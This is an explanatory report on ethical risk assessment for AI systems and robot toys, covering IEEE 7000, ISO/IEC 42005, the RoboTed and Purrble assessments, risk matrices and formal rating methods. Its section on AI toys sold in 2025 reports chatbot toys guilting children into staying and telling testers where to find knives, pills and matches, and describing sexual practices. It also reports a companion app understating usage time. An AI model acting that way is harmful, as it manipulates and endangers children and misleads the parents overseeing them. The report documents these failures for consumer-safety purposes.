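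An organisation first outlines how the system will operate, where people will use it and which outside services it depends on. It then recruits representatives of the people affected, including *indirect stakeholders*, who never use the system but live with its effects. A specialist called a Value Lead guides the work. *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2020) describes a telemedicine start-up that offered video consultations with a general practitioner, who would refer patients to specialists whom other doctors rated highly. The team named 20 stakeholders, including students who might want a sick note on exam day, elderly people without internet access, and young doctors whose reputations were not yet good enough to earn a high rating.

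The stakeholders and the project team answer three questions, each from a different tradition in moral philosophy:

1. What values would the system affect, for better or worse, if people used it on a large scale? This is the utilitarian question, about consequences.
2. What would it do to people's character in the long run? This comes from virtue ethics.
3. Which values at stake do those answering consider so important that they want society to preserve them? This comes from duty ethics.

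The standard encourages a fourth question where the local culture has its own ethical tradition. In the telemedicine case, the question about consequences produced the most ideas, while the question about character produced the most original ones. For example, doctors who rate one another may become greedy, competitive or dishonest, and patients may learn to lie to a doctor on a screen because it gets them a quick sick note. An engineer with an ordinary hazard list might have missed both, because the harm is to the character of someone who is getting what they want.

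Stakeholders' answers do not always name every value at stake. One stakeholder worried about patients faking illness and spoke of "accountability", and the value expert inferred that honesty was also at stake. The expert groups the answers into *core values*, such as privacy, and *value qualities*, which are specific aspects of a core value, such as anonymity or control over one's health data. The group then consults law and philosophy to fill gaps. For instance, the telemedicine stakeholders had not thought of data portability, although European data protection law recognises it.

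Next, the organisation's leaders and the stakeholders rank the core values. They apply seven criteria, including whether the system is good for society, whether the organisation avoids using people merely as a means, and whether leaders can accept personal responsibility for the order they choose. They must also consider existing ethical guidelines. Each pairing of a core value with a quality then becomes an *ethical value requirement*, a statement of what the organisation or the system must achieve. Engineers identify what could prevent each requirement from being met and write a *system requirement* to counter each threat. A numbered record, the Value Register, links every step.

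The head of the telemedicine firm wanted every patient to have equal access to good specialists, regardless of money or insurance. The table shows that value at each step of the chain. The core value, the quality and the system requirement come from the published case, and the other entries are illustrations.

| Step | Entry |
|---|---|
| Core value | Equality |
| Value quality | Patients do not lose care because the doctor has information that biases him |
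| Ethical value requirement | Doctors give uninsured patients the same care as insured ones |
| Threat | A doctor sees that a patient is uninsured and cuts the consultation short |
| System requirement | The doctor's screen does not show insurance status |
| Check after launch | Compare the length and outcome of consultations for the two groups |

Equality required more than software, because the firm also had to recruit specialists willing to treat poor patients at an affordable price. The standard calls for a more thorough analysis where a breach could do serious damage, as with the privacy of health records. The team works out what would happen to each stakeholder if the requirement were not met, assesses how realistic each threat is, chooses stronger controls for the worse cases and documents the residual risk.

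The ranking can change the hazards themselves. Spiekermann and Winkler advised the start-up to put knowledge first and become a platform on which doctors help each other with difficult cases. That version would have stored and shared more patient data, making privacy one of the five most important issues. The chief executive preferred equality and a lean help desk, which would hold less data but give patients more opportunity to abuse the service for quick referrals and sick notes. A team that begins its assessment after this choice will see only one of the two sets of hazards. Spiekermann and Winkler found that managers are less willing to change a product's purpose once the firm has fixed it, so the team will also have trouble reopening the choice.

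There are few other published uses, and most of the accounts come from Spiekermann's own group in Vienna. One concerns Yoma, a UNICEF platform, whose chief technology officer said the process would mean an "80–85% change" in how one designs a system and that he would definitely use it again. The method takes a lot of work. In the telemedicine case, grouping the answers alone took several days. A firm may also have to drop suppliers that refuse to open their systems to inspection.

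The method can also misjudge which values are central. The telemedicine team judged this by counting how often each value came up. Spiekermann and Winkler warn that frequent values can overshadow more essential ones that few people mention, and they want the expert to overrule the count when necessary. The count can miss harms that fall on a small group, because few people will mention them.

### Uses and misuses: ISO/IEC 42005

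An impact assessment under ISO/IEC 42005 starts from how people will use an AI system. Each assessment covers one system, according to *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025). *Impact Matters!* (2026) lists topics that include the system's purpose, its intended and unintended uses, possible misuse, the effects on the parties concerned, and technical information about the system, its data and its algorithm.

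A school might use a program that predicts which pupils may drop out, so that it can offer them tutoring. Using the same scores to choose pupils for advanced courses would be an unintended use. A teacher who looks up a neighbour's child is misusing the program. The parties affected include pupils, parents, teachers whose classes score badly, and new pupils who have no records. When assessors ask the technical questions, they may find that the attendance data record hospital appointments as truancy. They can then identify a specific hazard: a sick child could lose a place on an advanced course because of a score meant only for offering tutoring.

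This approach gives the most explicit attention to misuse of the four, and it leads the team to consider people who never use the system. According to *Framework, Standards, Applications and Best practices of Responsible AI* (2025), the standard is for organisations of any size that develop, supply or use AI, and it advises them on when in a system's life to carry out the assessment. In the school example, neither the vendor nor the school would find the hazard alone, because the vendor knows how absences are counted in the data and the school knows what the head teacher is tempted to do.

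The drawback of ISO/IEC 42005 is that it names topics but gives no concrete questions. *Impact Matters!* contrasts it with UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment, which does provide them. A team that follows ISO/IEC 42005 will know that it has to consider misuse, but it must identify the possible misuses itself.

Ethical hazards are harder to find in general-purpose technology because it has too many uses to list. A program that recognises objects in images can help find tumours or aim a drone. Spiekermann and Winkler cite Google's Project Maven, in which engineers were unpleasantly surprised to learn that their computer vision work would have a military use. They recommend analysing the context no later than when someone trains or adapts the system for a known industry. This is practical, but by then the original developers may have sold the technology and lost their say in how it is used.

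### How much depends on the team

One objection to all four methods is that the result depends on who takes part. Menon and Rainer write that people usually identify ethical hazards ad hoc, if at all, and that the outcome depends mainly on how good the team is.

Menon and colleagues' own workshops offer some evidence for this, partly by accident. The hazards they report from their session with five researchers include erosion of confidence and lack of associative control but not cultural flattening, which seems to have come from the thirteen teenage school students. The students also recognised more quickly that the ideas of wellness and sociability built into the robot might not suit every culture. Menon and colleagues attribute this partly to the groups' different demographics. The comparison is only suggestive, because the groups were tiny, looked at different robots and may not have covered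 the same functions.

The students' opinion of the method is weaker evidence. Of those who answered the relevant question, 75 per cent thought they would have missed at least one hazard without it. They could not know this, and there was no comparison class that discussed hazards without the method.

In an exercise in Vienna, two groups of students analysed a system for tracking customers inside a fashion shop popular with older people. One group had read a list of ethical principles and named privacy as the most important challenge. The control group went to the shop without reading the list and talked to the customers. It concluded that the central value was helpfulness, and that older customers cared less about privacy if they got good service in return. Spiekermann and Winkler take this as a sign that lists prime people to find the issues on them.

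The exercise does not quite show that. The groups differed in two ways, since one read a list and the other visited the shop, and the visit alone could explain the result. The first group also arguably did better at finding hazards, because it identified a risk, whereas the second identified a benefit and a reason customers might overlook the risk. IEEE 7000 reintroduces lists at the ranking stage, when leaders consult laws and guidelines, and Spiekermann and Winkler expect privacy to move back up the ranking then.

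*Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy* (2022) makes a broader case against relying on lists. It argues that published principles concentrate on preventing harm and neglect good effects, narrow attention to the values they promote, and can distract a team from what matters in a particular setting. But in its own study, open questions also produced narrow answers. In that study, 71 trainee IT professionals applied the three philosophical questions to three products. Each theory brought out different issues, but the trainees over-represented individual values and already fashionable ones and neglected social and environmental issues, apparently because they already had a list of values in mind.

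In *The Power of Ethics*, Bednar and Spiekermann (2023) compared the three ethical questions with product roadmapping, the ordinary business practice of planning a product's features from market needs and expected technology. They tested the methods on a bicycle courier app, a smart teddy bear and a telemedicine system. Participants who used the ethical questions came up with more than three times as many value ideas and anticipated negative effects on a wider range of people.

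It seems plausible that the questions help, but roadmapping is a weak comparison because it wasn't designed to find harms. Comparing the questions with BS 8611's table would be much more informative. The number of ideas is also a poor measure of success. In the telemedicine case, Spiekermann and Winkler contrast 12 values in the firm's business plan with 467 positive and negative effects that the stakeholders found, but those effects fell into only 14 groups of values. Still, the stakeholders' groups covered the dishonesty and the damage to doctors' relationships that the plan had left out.

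One way to depend less on inspiration is to borrow a method from safety engineering. Zhou and Chen use System Theoretic Process Analysis, which starts from the *losses* that stakeholders refuse to accept, such as a loss of fairness. Analysts map who or what controls each part of the system, look for control actions that could lead to a loss, and work out what might cause those actions. Zhou and Chen apply the method to a program that shortlists job applicants. It traces routes to a known harm systematically, but someone has to name the loss first, so the analysis leaves out any harm that nobody has thought of.

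A team could estimate how many hazards it has missed by using a technique that biologists developed for counting animals and that software inspectors sometimes use. Suppose two teams assess the same robot separately. One finds 20 hazards, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's hazards, so if it is equally good at finding all the others, its 15 are about half of the total, and the total is about 30. Together the teams have found 25, which leaves roughly five. The estimate is too low if the teams share blind spots, as two groups of engineers probably would. Even so, it would help a company decide whether to keep looking, and it would take one more workshop. Menon and colleagues nearly had the data for such an estimate, but they merged the two groups' hazards into one table.

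Language models could serve as a cheap extra team for finding ethical hazards, but the evidence so far comes from the related task of rating cybersecurity risks. *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026) compared the ratings of five models from 2025, including ChatGPT 5 and Claude Opus 4.1, with those of human experts on a set of cybersecurity scenarios. On average, the models rated the risks 1.66 points lower. The experts may have rated the risks too high, and stronger models have since appeared, but a company that let one of these five decide which hazards to pursue would probably have dropped some that its experts would have kept.

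Using a model to suggest hazards is safer than using it to dismiss them, because a person can cross out a bad suggestion. The greater worry is that a model will mostly repeat the hazards that people have written about most. If so, its list will resemble that of the 71 trainees, and their agreement will look more reassuring than it should.

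## A complete assessment of two robot toys

Alan Winfield and his colleagues have published full ethical risk assessments of two robot toys. Winfield and Winkle (2020) assessed RoboTed, an imaginary robot teddy bear. *Ethical Risk Assessment for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) repeats that assessment and adds one of Purrble, a plush animal that parents can buy. Companies have since begun selling toys that closely resemble RoboTed, and consumer groups have tested them, so some of the predictions about RoboTed can now be checked.

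### RoboTed, an imaginary teddy bear

RoboTed is a simplified version of Teddy, the robot bear in Steven Spielberg's 2001 film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*. It learns its owner's face and name and turns to look at her. It responds to hugs and tickles, tells stories that she can interrupt with questions, and encourages her to sing along with its songs. Her parents can also use it as a child minder by watching, listening and speaking through it remotely.

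The bear has cameras for eyes, touch sensors, and motors in its arms and legs that let it shuffle and crawl. It connects to the internet over Wi-Fi. Its speech recognition and chatbot run on remote computers, while the bear itself produces the voice.

The assessors sorted the hazards under four headings and rated each risk high, medium or low. In the 2020 version, Winfield and Winkle define the rating as the likelihood that the risk will occur.

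| Heading | Hazard | Risk | Rating | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | Tripping | Someone falls over the bear as it crawls | Medium | An audible crawling sound |
| Physical | Battery overheating | A faulty battery or charger overheats or catches fire | Medium | Ordinary rechargeable batteries instead of lithium-ion ones |
| Psychological | Addiction | The child plays obsessively and neglects her family | Medium | Explore a "RoboTed needs to sleep now" function |
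| Psychological | Deception | The child believes the bear has feelings for her | Medium | A chatbot that avoids language suggesting feelings |
| Psychological | Over-trust by the child | She cannot tell whether her parents are listening | High | A notification in child-minder mode, and the parents' own voices |
| Psychological | Over-trust by parents | They come to rely on the child minder | High | Remove the child minder |
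| Psychological | Uncanny valley (unease at a robot that is almost lifelike) | The child becomes afraid of the bear | Low | A cartoon voice; early trials with children |
| Privacy and security | Weak security | Hackers take over the sensors and controls | High | Strong encryption and good password protection |
| Privacy and security | Loss of privacy | Thieves take images and recordings of the child | Medium | Immediate deletion of personal data, in a way auditors can check |
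| Privacy and security | Lack of transparency | Nobody can investigate an accident | High | A secure data logger inside the bear |
| Environmental | Unsustainable materials | The bear uses materials with a high carbon cost | Medium | Sustainable fur; less plastic |
| Environmental | Unrepairability | One fault ends the bear's life | Medium | Replaceable parts, especially the battery |
| Environmental | Unrecyclability | Old bears go to landfill | Medium | Parts that are easy to recycle |

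The most drastic mitigation is removing the child minder. The assessors could have proposed a warning in the manual instead, but parents would still have had a bear that seemed able to look after a toddler while they were out of the room. The assessors judged the risk and its consequences too great for a warning alone. Since they considered consequences, they were evidently, and rightly, weighing severity as well as likelihood.

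Removing the child minder removes another of the four high-rated risks. While the function exists, a girl may tell the bear a secret without knowing that her parents are listening. She may also tell it something she is too embarrassed to say to their faces, hoping they will hear, when they are not listening. Without the function, neither mistake is possible, and the notification and the parents' voices listed in the table become unnecessary.

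The data logger records what the bear did and how it responded, so that investigators can find out why a child came to harm and the maker can correct the fault. Unlike the other measures, it does nothing to prevent the first accident. To protect the family's privacy, the logger would store only the last few hours of data, inside the bear. That would be enough to explain a fall, but not a dependence that had developed over six months.

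Some of the mitigations work against each other. A bear that "needs to sleep" gives the child a reason to stop playing but also suggests that it is alive, a belief that the restrictions on the chatbot's language are meant to discourage. A bear that only announced the end of playtime would avoid this problem. Winfield and Winkle only propose exploring the sleep function, and trials could show whether children take it literally.

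### Purrble, a real toy with no internet connection

Purrble is meant to help children manage their emotions. Its makers present it as a vulnerable creature that is often anxious. It vibrates to imitate a fast heartbeat, which slows when a child cuddles it and eventually becomes a purr. The idea is that a child who soothes the toy also calms herself and will start to fetch it when she is upset.

Purrble's technology is very simple, and any emotion it seems to have is imagined by the person holding it. It has touch sensors on its back and sides and a motion sensor that detects rapid movement or being upside down. It can growl and chirp but not talk, and it cannot move around. Its program is a *finite-state machine*, which switches between a fixed set of states according to simple rules. The program also keeps a running score. In an example from Winfield and colleagues, a touch on the back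 adds one point and turning the toy upside down subtracts 20.

| Heading | Hazard | Risk | Rating | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | Injury | The hard battery pack hurts someone when a child throws or drops the toy | Low | Thicker fur over the battery pack |
| Physical | Poor hygiene | Children who share the toy spread disease | Medium | Removable, washable fur |
| Psychological | Disturbed relationships | The toy disrupts a home or worsens existing tensions | Low, medium or high | None yet; needs further analysis |
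| Psychological | Dependency | The child becomes more anxious when the toy is unavailable | Medium | Less time with the toy; a battery indicator |
| Psychological | Over-reliance | Adults use it as a quick fix and ignore deeper problems | Low to medium | Consider other kinds of support too |
| Psychological | Nurturing machines | The child feels responsible for the toy | Low | Behaviour that is not too needy |
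| Psychological | Weaker interaction skills | The child spends less time with people and animals | Medium | Limited use; encouragement to interact with others |
| Psychological | Animal welfare | The toy takes the place of a pet | Low | Consider other options too |
| Psychological | Negative symbolism | Others see the toy as a sign of mental illness | Medium | Care over how the maker advertises it |
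| Privacy and security | None | None | None | None |
| Environmental | The same three as for RoboTed | The same | Medium | Sustainable materials, a rechargeable battery, recyclable parts |

Purrble has no camera or internet connection and stores no data, so the assessment has no entries under privacy and security. It does not crawl, so it cannot trip anyone that way. Two physical hazards remain, and the assessors rated one of them low. They left out hazards that any toy might have, such as a loose eye that could choke a child, because the manufacturer, Sproutel, told them that Purrble met international toy safety standards.

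The number of psychological hazards did not fall in the same way. RoboTed has five and Purrble has seven. Purrble's hazards show that removing the chatbot, cameras and network from a toy will not prevent a child from depending on it. The higher count does not make Purrble the more dangerous toy, since a team can split one hazard into several.

Purrble's neediness is also harder to remove than RoboTed's affectionate language, because RoboTed can tell stories without claiming to like anyone, while Purrble works by appearing to need comfort. The designers therefore kept the interactions fairly short. Dependency remains a medium risk because a child who has learned to calm herself with Purrble could become more anxious if the batteries die, a sibling has the toy, or someone loses it.

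The greatest gap in the assessment concerns family relationships. A toy that soothes a child in one home might worsen tensions in another, and Winfield and colleagues mention fostered and adopted families and homes affected by trauma. They gave the hazard all three ratings because the risk depends so much on the household, and left the analysis for another study. It is the only Purrble hazard whose risk might be high, and it has no mitigation.

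Many of the other mitigations depend on adults. Parents have to limit playing time, and teachers have to notice when a child needs more help than a toy can give. The toys' software cannot be changed after they leave the factory, which protects them from hackers but also prevents Sproutel from adding a time limit to toys it has already sold.

Winfield and colleagues also rate over-reliance and the replacement of pets as fairly low risks, partly because Purrble is new to the market. This reasoning is doubtful, because higher sales would expose more children to the toy but would not by themselves make any one child more likely to be harmed. Their advice to repeat the assessment if sales grow or other groups start using the toy is still sound, since new users may bring new hazards.

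### Limits the authors admit

Winfield and colleagues repeat the earlier warnings that the process is subjective and that over-trust has no agreed measure. They add that there is also no agreed measure of when a child has become too dependent on a toy. They therefore want design teams to consult a wide range of users, with help from psychologists or social scientists, instead of trusting their own judgement.

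They used the 2016 edition of BS 8611 and also found hazards missing from its list. At least five of RoboTed's 13 hazards were not on it: the uncanny valley, weak security, lack of transparency, unrepairability and unrecyclability. The list was even less help in finding Purrble's indirect effects, such as a quarrel between siblings that turns into bullying. They credit their range of expertise, which included psychology, ethics and social robotics, for finding those effects.

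Some of Purrble's assessors were researchers working on the toy, as Helena Webb, one of the authors, explains in Horizon's *Ethical Risk Assessment for Social Robots*. Their knowledge must have helped, and the paper does record that the toy could cause the anxiety it is supposed to relieve. A company wanting a more searching assessment would still do well to include someone with no stake in the product.

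Winfield and colleagues also do not know whether a company could make an adequate return if it adopted every mitigation. They are not concerned about lost sales of unethical products, such as My Friend Cayla, a doll that Germany banned for privacy reasons.

### AI toys on sale in 2025

By 2025, parents could buy something close to RoboTed for $99. Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) bought four AI toys to test for *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, a report for the US PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group. The fourth could not hold an internet connection, so they tested three: Kumma, a teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy; Grok, a plush rocket from Curio, unrelated to the chatbot of the same name; and Miko 3, a small robot on wheels.

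The toys displayed several of the hazards in the RoboTed assessment, often without the mitigations it proposed.

| RoboTed hazard | Proposed mitigation | Findings of Murray and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | No language suggesting feelings | Miko 3 told a tester it would feel "very sad" if the tester went away |
| Addiction | A sleep function | No toy had a working time limit for its chatbot; Miko 3 gave rewards for daily use |
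| Over-trust by the child | Make it obvious when parents are listening | Curio's app gives parents full transcripts of what the child says |
| Weak security | Strong encryption | Kumma's set-up required an unsecured wireless hotspot |
| Loss of privacy | Immediate deletion of personal data | Miko may keep biometric data for up to three years; Curio says it deletes audio promptly but keeps transcripts for 90 days |

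Miko 3 sometimes resisted when testers tried to leave. When one tester said they wanted to play with friends, the robot started a nursery-rhyme video. Murray and colleagues could not tell whether the company had intended this, but the effect on a five-year-old might be the same either way.

Parents could over-trust these toys too, though not quite as Winfield and Winkle had imagined. Miko advertised screen-time limits for paying subscribers. The testers subscribed and set a limit of 30 minutes a day, but the robot kept running past it because the limit applied only to part of the phone app. The app also reported 19 minutes of use in a week when the testers had used the robot for more than an hour. A parent who relied on those figures would think excessive play was under control.

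RoboTed has a chatbot, but none of the 13 hazards in its assessment concerns what the chatbot might tell a child, the hazard that later caused the most alarm. In tests of three toys, Kumma told testers where to find knives, pills and matches. In conversations lasting more than ten minutes, it also discussed sexual practices in detail and brought up new ones itself. The other two toys mostly deflected such questions, though Miko 3 said where matches might be, even with the user's age set to five.

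The technology may partly explain the omission. Murray and colleagues compare the new toys with Hello Barbie, a talking doll from 2015 that chose its replies from thousands of prewritten lines. Its maker could read every line before selling the doll. The chatbots in the newer toys compose their own replies, and the safeguards against harmful ones can weaken as a conversation goes on. A team assessing RoboTed today would have to give harmful content its own row and include long conversations in its tests.

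These tests show how the toys can behave, but not how often children encounter that behaviour. Researchers deliberately raised difficult subjects, and the toys' answers to the same question varied from one occasion to another. Murray and colleagues accept that a child would be unlikely to ask about sex in the way they did. They also say it is too early for long-term studies, so the predictions about dependency remain untested. A toy that begs a child to stay is evidence of the hazard, but researchers would have to follow children for years to measure the harm.

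### How makers, shops and lawmakers responded

OpenAI, whose model Kumma used by default, suspended FoloToy for violating its policies, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025). FoloToy temporarily stopped selling its AI toys, and Combs (2025) reported that the company changed the bear after an internal safety audit. The changes seem to have worked. When PIRG tested seven toys in 2026, Kumma cut off inappropriate conversations even in longer chats, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026).

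Alilo's response was less successful. After PIRG criticized its plastic bunny, which it markets for children as young as three, the company said in December 2025 that it was carrying out a "rigorous and detailed review", but the bunny gave sexually explicit answers again in the 2026 tests. A stuffed panda from GoLabs listed ten places to look for knives. Daily Voice also reports that a robotic pet from Ropet photographed a researcher while in "Minor Mode", a setting the company says prevents new photos.

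Researchers who retested Miko's robot found it less likely to protest when they ended a conversation, and parents could now switch the chatbot off entirely. *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026) reports the company's claim that Miko beats leading general-purpose models on the company's own child-safety benchmarks. The outside retest is better evidence because the people who ran it had no reason to favor the robot. PIRG is not neutral, since its campaign director, R.J. Cross, told Giella that adding AI to products for children does not make sense, but its researchers reported improvements as well as failures.

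Other groups objected to AI toys as a category. In January, Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) gave them an overall rating of "Unacceptable", citing developmental, privacy, safety and attachment risks. In November, more than 155 organisations and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling chatbot toys for children until independent tests showed they were safe. *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that, in a test by NBC News, a plush cat from Contixo described historical atrocities in graphic detail.

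Amazon has since removed toys from at least eight brands, according to the campaign group Fairplay, and now requires makers of AI toys to get approval before selling them. The removals included Miko's products, despite the improvements. Fairplay says eBay had not taken the same step by early December.

Two American states have gone further. California's four-year moratorium on the manufacture and sale of certain companion chatbot toys for children under 16 begins on 1 January 2027. New York's five-year moratorium covers certain chatbot toys for children aged 12 and under and takes effect on 22 February. Both states have in effect treated a class of toys as Winfield and Winkle treated the child minder. Purrble has no chatbot, so these laws appear not to cover it or address the risk that a child comes to depend on it.

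### The EU Toy Safety Regulation

The European Union will continue to allow AI toys but will require manufacturers to consider children's mental as well as physical health. The current Toy Safety Directive sets general health and safety requirements, and the European Commission lists the particular risks it covers as physical and mechanical, flammability, chemical, electrical, hygiene and radioactivity, with no separate category for mental health. Under the new Toy Safety Regulation, safety assessments of connected toys and toys with digital features must also address risks to mental health, according to the Product Compliance Institute's *ToysEU* (2025). These toys must also meet cybersecurity requirements.

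The European Parliament's *Toy safety*, a press release on the new rules, states the duty more cautiously, saying that manufacturers should, "where appropriate", make sure that a digital toy will not endanger a child's mental health. They must carry out the assessment before they put a toy on the market. The duty could plausibly apply to Purrble, which runs on software but is not a connected toy. A manufacturer would then have to show that a child will not depend too much on a toy, which Winfield and colleagues describe as difficult because there is no agreed way to measure dependence.

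The regulation entered into force on 1 January 2026, but most of it will not apply until 1 August 2030. Until then, the law firm Baker McKenzie notes, toys must comply with the old directive. A girl who receives a talking bear for her third birthday this month will be six when the new duty applies. Even then, shops may go on selling toys that were placed on the market under the directive before that date, according to Eduverse's *Toy Safety Regulation (Regulation (EU) 2025/2509)*.

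An assessment before sale also has to cover the ways owners can change the toy after they buy it. Kumma's owners could choose a different chatbot through a website, and the bear gave its most detailed instructions for lighting a match when it ran a model other than the default. A manufacturer that tested only the default model would have missed those instructions.

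## How a risk is rated and judged acceptable

The assessors of RoboTed rated each hazard high, medium or low. Such a rating combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. The company then decides separately whether the risk is small enough for it to sell the product. Engineers have formulas for rating risks and, for some machines, published limits on acceptable risk. The formulas can be adapted fairly well to ethical harms, but hardly any limits exist for those harms.

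### The formula

The simplest way to combine the probability of a harm with its severity is to multiply them:

Risk = P × S

According to a note in CEN's draft standard prEN 18228, the probability of harm includes people's exposure to the hazardous situation and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. One way to write this is P = E × H × (1 − A), where E is the chance of exposure, H is the chance that exposure leads to harm if nobody steps in, and A is the chance that somebody steps in.

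Suppose a home robot carries hot soup. In half of all homes, it will pass close to a toddler during a year (E = 0.5). In 4 per cent of those homes, it will tip the bowl towards the child (H = 0.04), and three times out of four a parent will pull the child away (A = 0.75). The chance of a scald is 0.5 × 0.04 × (1 − 0.75) = 0.005, or one home in 200 each year.

BS 8611's looser wording, "frequency and severity of exposure", leaves out the seriousness of the harm, but it accounts for repeated exposure, which matters because psychological harm often builds up. A robot that tells its owner forty times a day that it missed him exposes him to the hazard much more than one that says so once a week, and an assessor who records only whether he is exposed will miss the difference. A team can use both definitions by estimating P from how often and how intensely people are exposed to the hazard, then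 multiplying P by the severity of the harm.

### A small risk matrix and Cox's objection

Few teams have figures as exact as those for the soup, so most use a risk matrix, a grid that sorts probability and severity into bands and rates each cell. In this invented example, the probability is for one household in one year, and severity is scored from 0 to 100 points.

| Probability | Severity below 10 | Severity 10 to 49 | Severity 50 or more |
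|---|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | Medium | High | High |
| 10% to 49% | Low | Medium | High |
| Below 10% | Low | Low | Medium |

A team uses the grid to compare two hazards of a home robot:

| Hazard | Probability | Severity | P × S | Matrix rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot bruises someone's shin (physical) | 60% | 2 | 1.2 | Medium |
| Bedroom recordings leak (informational) | 9% | 45 | 4.05 | Low |

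The leak carries more than three times the risk of the bruise, but the matrix rates it lower. A company that dealt with its medium risks first would pad the robot's corners before encrypting the camera.

Changing the ratings does not solve the problem. If the team relabels the top left cell as low, the bruise is no longer rated above the leak. But a hazard with a 90 per cent probability and a severity of 9 (a product of 8.1) is now rated low, while one with an 11 per cent probability and a severity of 11 (a product of about 1.2) is rated medium.

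In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed mathematically that a risk matrix can give a higher rating to the smaller of two risks. A typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, perhaps less than 10 per cent. A matrix can do worse than chance when the frequent hazards are mild and the severe ones are rare.

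A two-by-two grid of probability and severity can rank risks in the wrong order. Both scales run from 0 to 1 and divide at 0.5. Cox considers hazards whose two values add up to 0.75. A hazard with 0.375 on both scales is rated low, and its risk, probability times severity, is about 0.14. A hazard with a probability of 0.65 and a severity of 0.10 is rated medium, but its risk is only 0.065. Every medium hazard in this set has a smaller risk than every low one, so a manager comparing a medium hazard with a low one would do better choosing at random than using the ratings.

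This matters for ethical risk because many products cause both frequent small annoyances and rare grave harms. The matrix takes little effort and gets people to discuss risks, and a company may have good reason to fear a rare disaster more than P × S implies. But that fear makes the low rating for the leak harder to defend. The remedy is to write the estimated numbers, or at least a range, beside the rating.

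The numbers also have a weakness, because they rely on someone's judgment of how different harms compare on a common severity scale. Here, a leak of bedroom recordings was judged 22.5 times as bad as a bruised shin. If another team gives the leak 12 points, its product falls to 1.08 and the bruise becomes the larger risk. The matrix rating stays the same, so a reader who sees only the matrix can't tell that the teams disagreed.

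### Rating harm to rights: HUDERIA

HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's method, asks about four things:

- *Scale* is how grave the effect would be for the people concerned.
- *Scope* is how many people it would reach.
- *Reversibility* is how far anyone could restore those people to the position they were in before.
- *Probability* is how likely the effect is.

The first three are parts of severity. They resemble the test in the United Nations' Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which is based on the scale of an abuse, its scope and whether anyone can remedy it.

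The home robot's two hazards differ greatly under these headings. A bruise is slight, affects one person and heals, while a leak is grave, affects everyone the camera has filmed, including visitors, and can't be reversed because nobody can recall the copies. An assessor who has filled in the four answers is much less likely to give the leak a low rating by accident.

Scope also shows how many households could be harmed at once, which the household matrix cannot. Suppose the company has sold 10,000 robots. If thieves break into them one at a time, a 9 per cent yearly risk means about 900 leaks a year. If all the recordings are on one server, it means a 9 per cent chance each year that they all leak together. The expected number of victims is the same, but the second design could harm all 10,000 households at once.

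A further difficulty is that someone can violate a right without causing damage. Under CEN's draft, an act can be an *interference* with a right even if it causes no material or immaterial detriment. Reading someone's personal information without consent counts even if it has no consequences, as does covert surveillance that the target never discovers. The victim's perception is relevant but not decisive.

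The draft counts an intrusion itself as harm, but it defines severity as a measure of a hazard's possible consequences. If a technician watches the bedroom camera once and tells no one, there may be no consequences to measure, and a provider could be tempted to score the severity as close to zero. HUDERIA's question about gravity seems the better guide, provided that assessors apply it to the intrusion as well as to its consequences.

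### Attempts to calculate ethical risk

Three groups of researchers proposed more formal methods in 2025. All three methods still require judgement, but each shows where the calculation depends on it.

**Constraint programming.** Brayé, Bricout and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Ethical Risk Reduction for Medical Intelligent Systems with Constraint Programming*, compare three formulas for scoring the risks of medical AI. Experts rate likelihood and severity from 1 to 6. With plausible ratings for the bruise and the leak, the formulas disagree about which is worse:

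| Formula | Bruise (likelihood 6, severity 1) | Leak (likelihood 2, severity 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the two | 3.5 | 3 |
| Likelihood × severity | 6 | 8 |
| Likelihood × severity squared | 6 | 32 |

Brayé and colleagues leave the choice of formula to the expert panel. The panel therefore decides how many small harms equal one grave harm, even though the choice looks technical.

The panel sets a ceiling on the acceptable threat to each ethical requirement, such as explainability or confidentiality. A tool for diagnosing skin cancer would have a strict ceiling for explainability and a looser one for environmental effects. A table records how strongly each risk affects each requirement, from 0 to 1. The threat to a requirement is the average of the risk scores, weighted by these values, and it must not exceed the ceiling. A solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set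 of constraints, looks for risk scores that keep every threat within its ceiling while making the smallest score as high as possible. These scores give the panel targets that require no more reduction than necessary. The panel must still find mitigations that reach the targets and estimate how much each one helps.

Brayé and colleagues tested three solvers on 810 artificial cases with up to 500 risks and 400 requirements. The best one, which used constraint programming, took less than a second with either of the first two formulas. With the formula that squares severity, it usually finished within four seconds but failed to finish within five minutes on 4 of the 81 problem sizes. The researchers filled the cases with random numbers, so the experiment shows that the calculation is fast but not that a hospital using it would harm fewer patients.

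The weighted average is also worrying because adding trivial risks can lower it. Suppose a confidentiality requirement has a ceiling of 0.2, and the only risk that bears on it scores 0.9, so the system fails. If the panel then lists nine trivial risks that each score 0.1 and bear equally on confidentiality, the average falls to 0.18 and the system passes, even though the grave risk has not been reduced. A ceiling for each individual risk would prevent this.

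**Fuzzy logic.** A matrix divides values into bands with fixed boundaries, so a severity of 9 can rate differently from a severity of 10. Fuzzy logic makes the change gradual by letting a value belong partly to two bands. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (Dyoub and Lisi, 2025) applies it to a care robot whose patient, a competent adult, refuses her medicine. The robot rates the severity of her illness and her mental condition from 0 to 10, and rules written by experts turn the two ratings into a risk level. The robot accepts her refusal if the risk is low, tries again later if it is medium, and tries again immediately if it is high.

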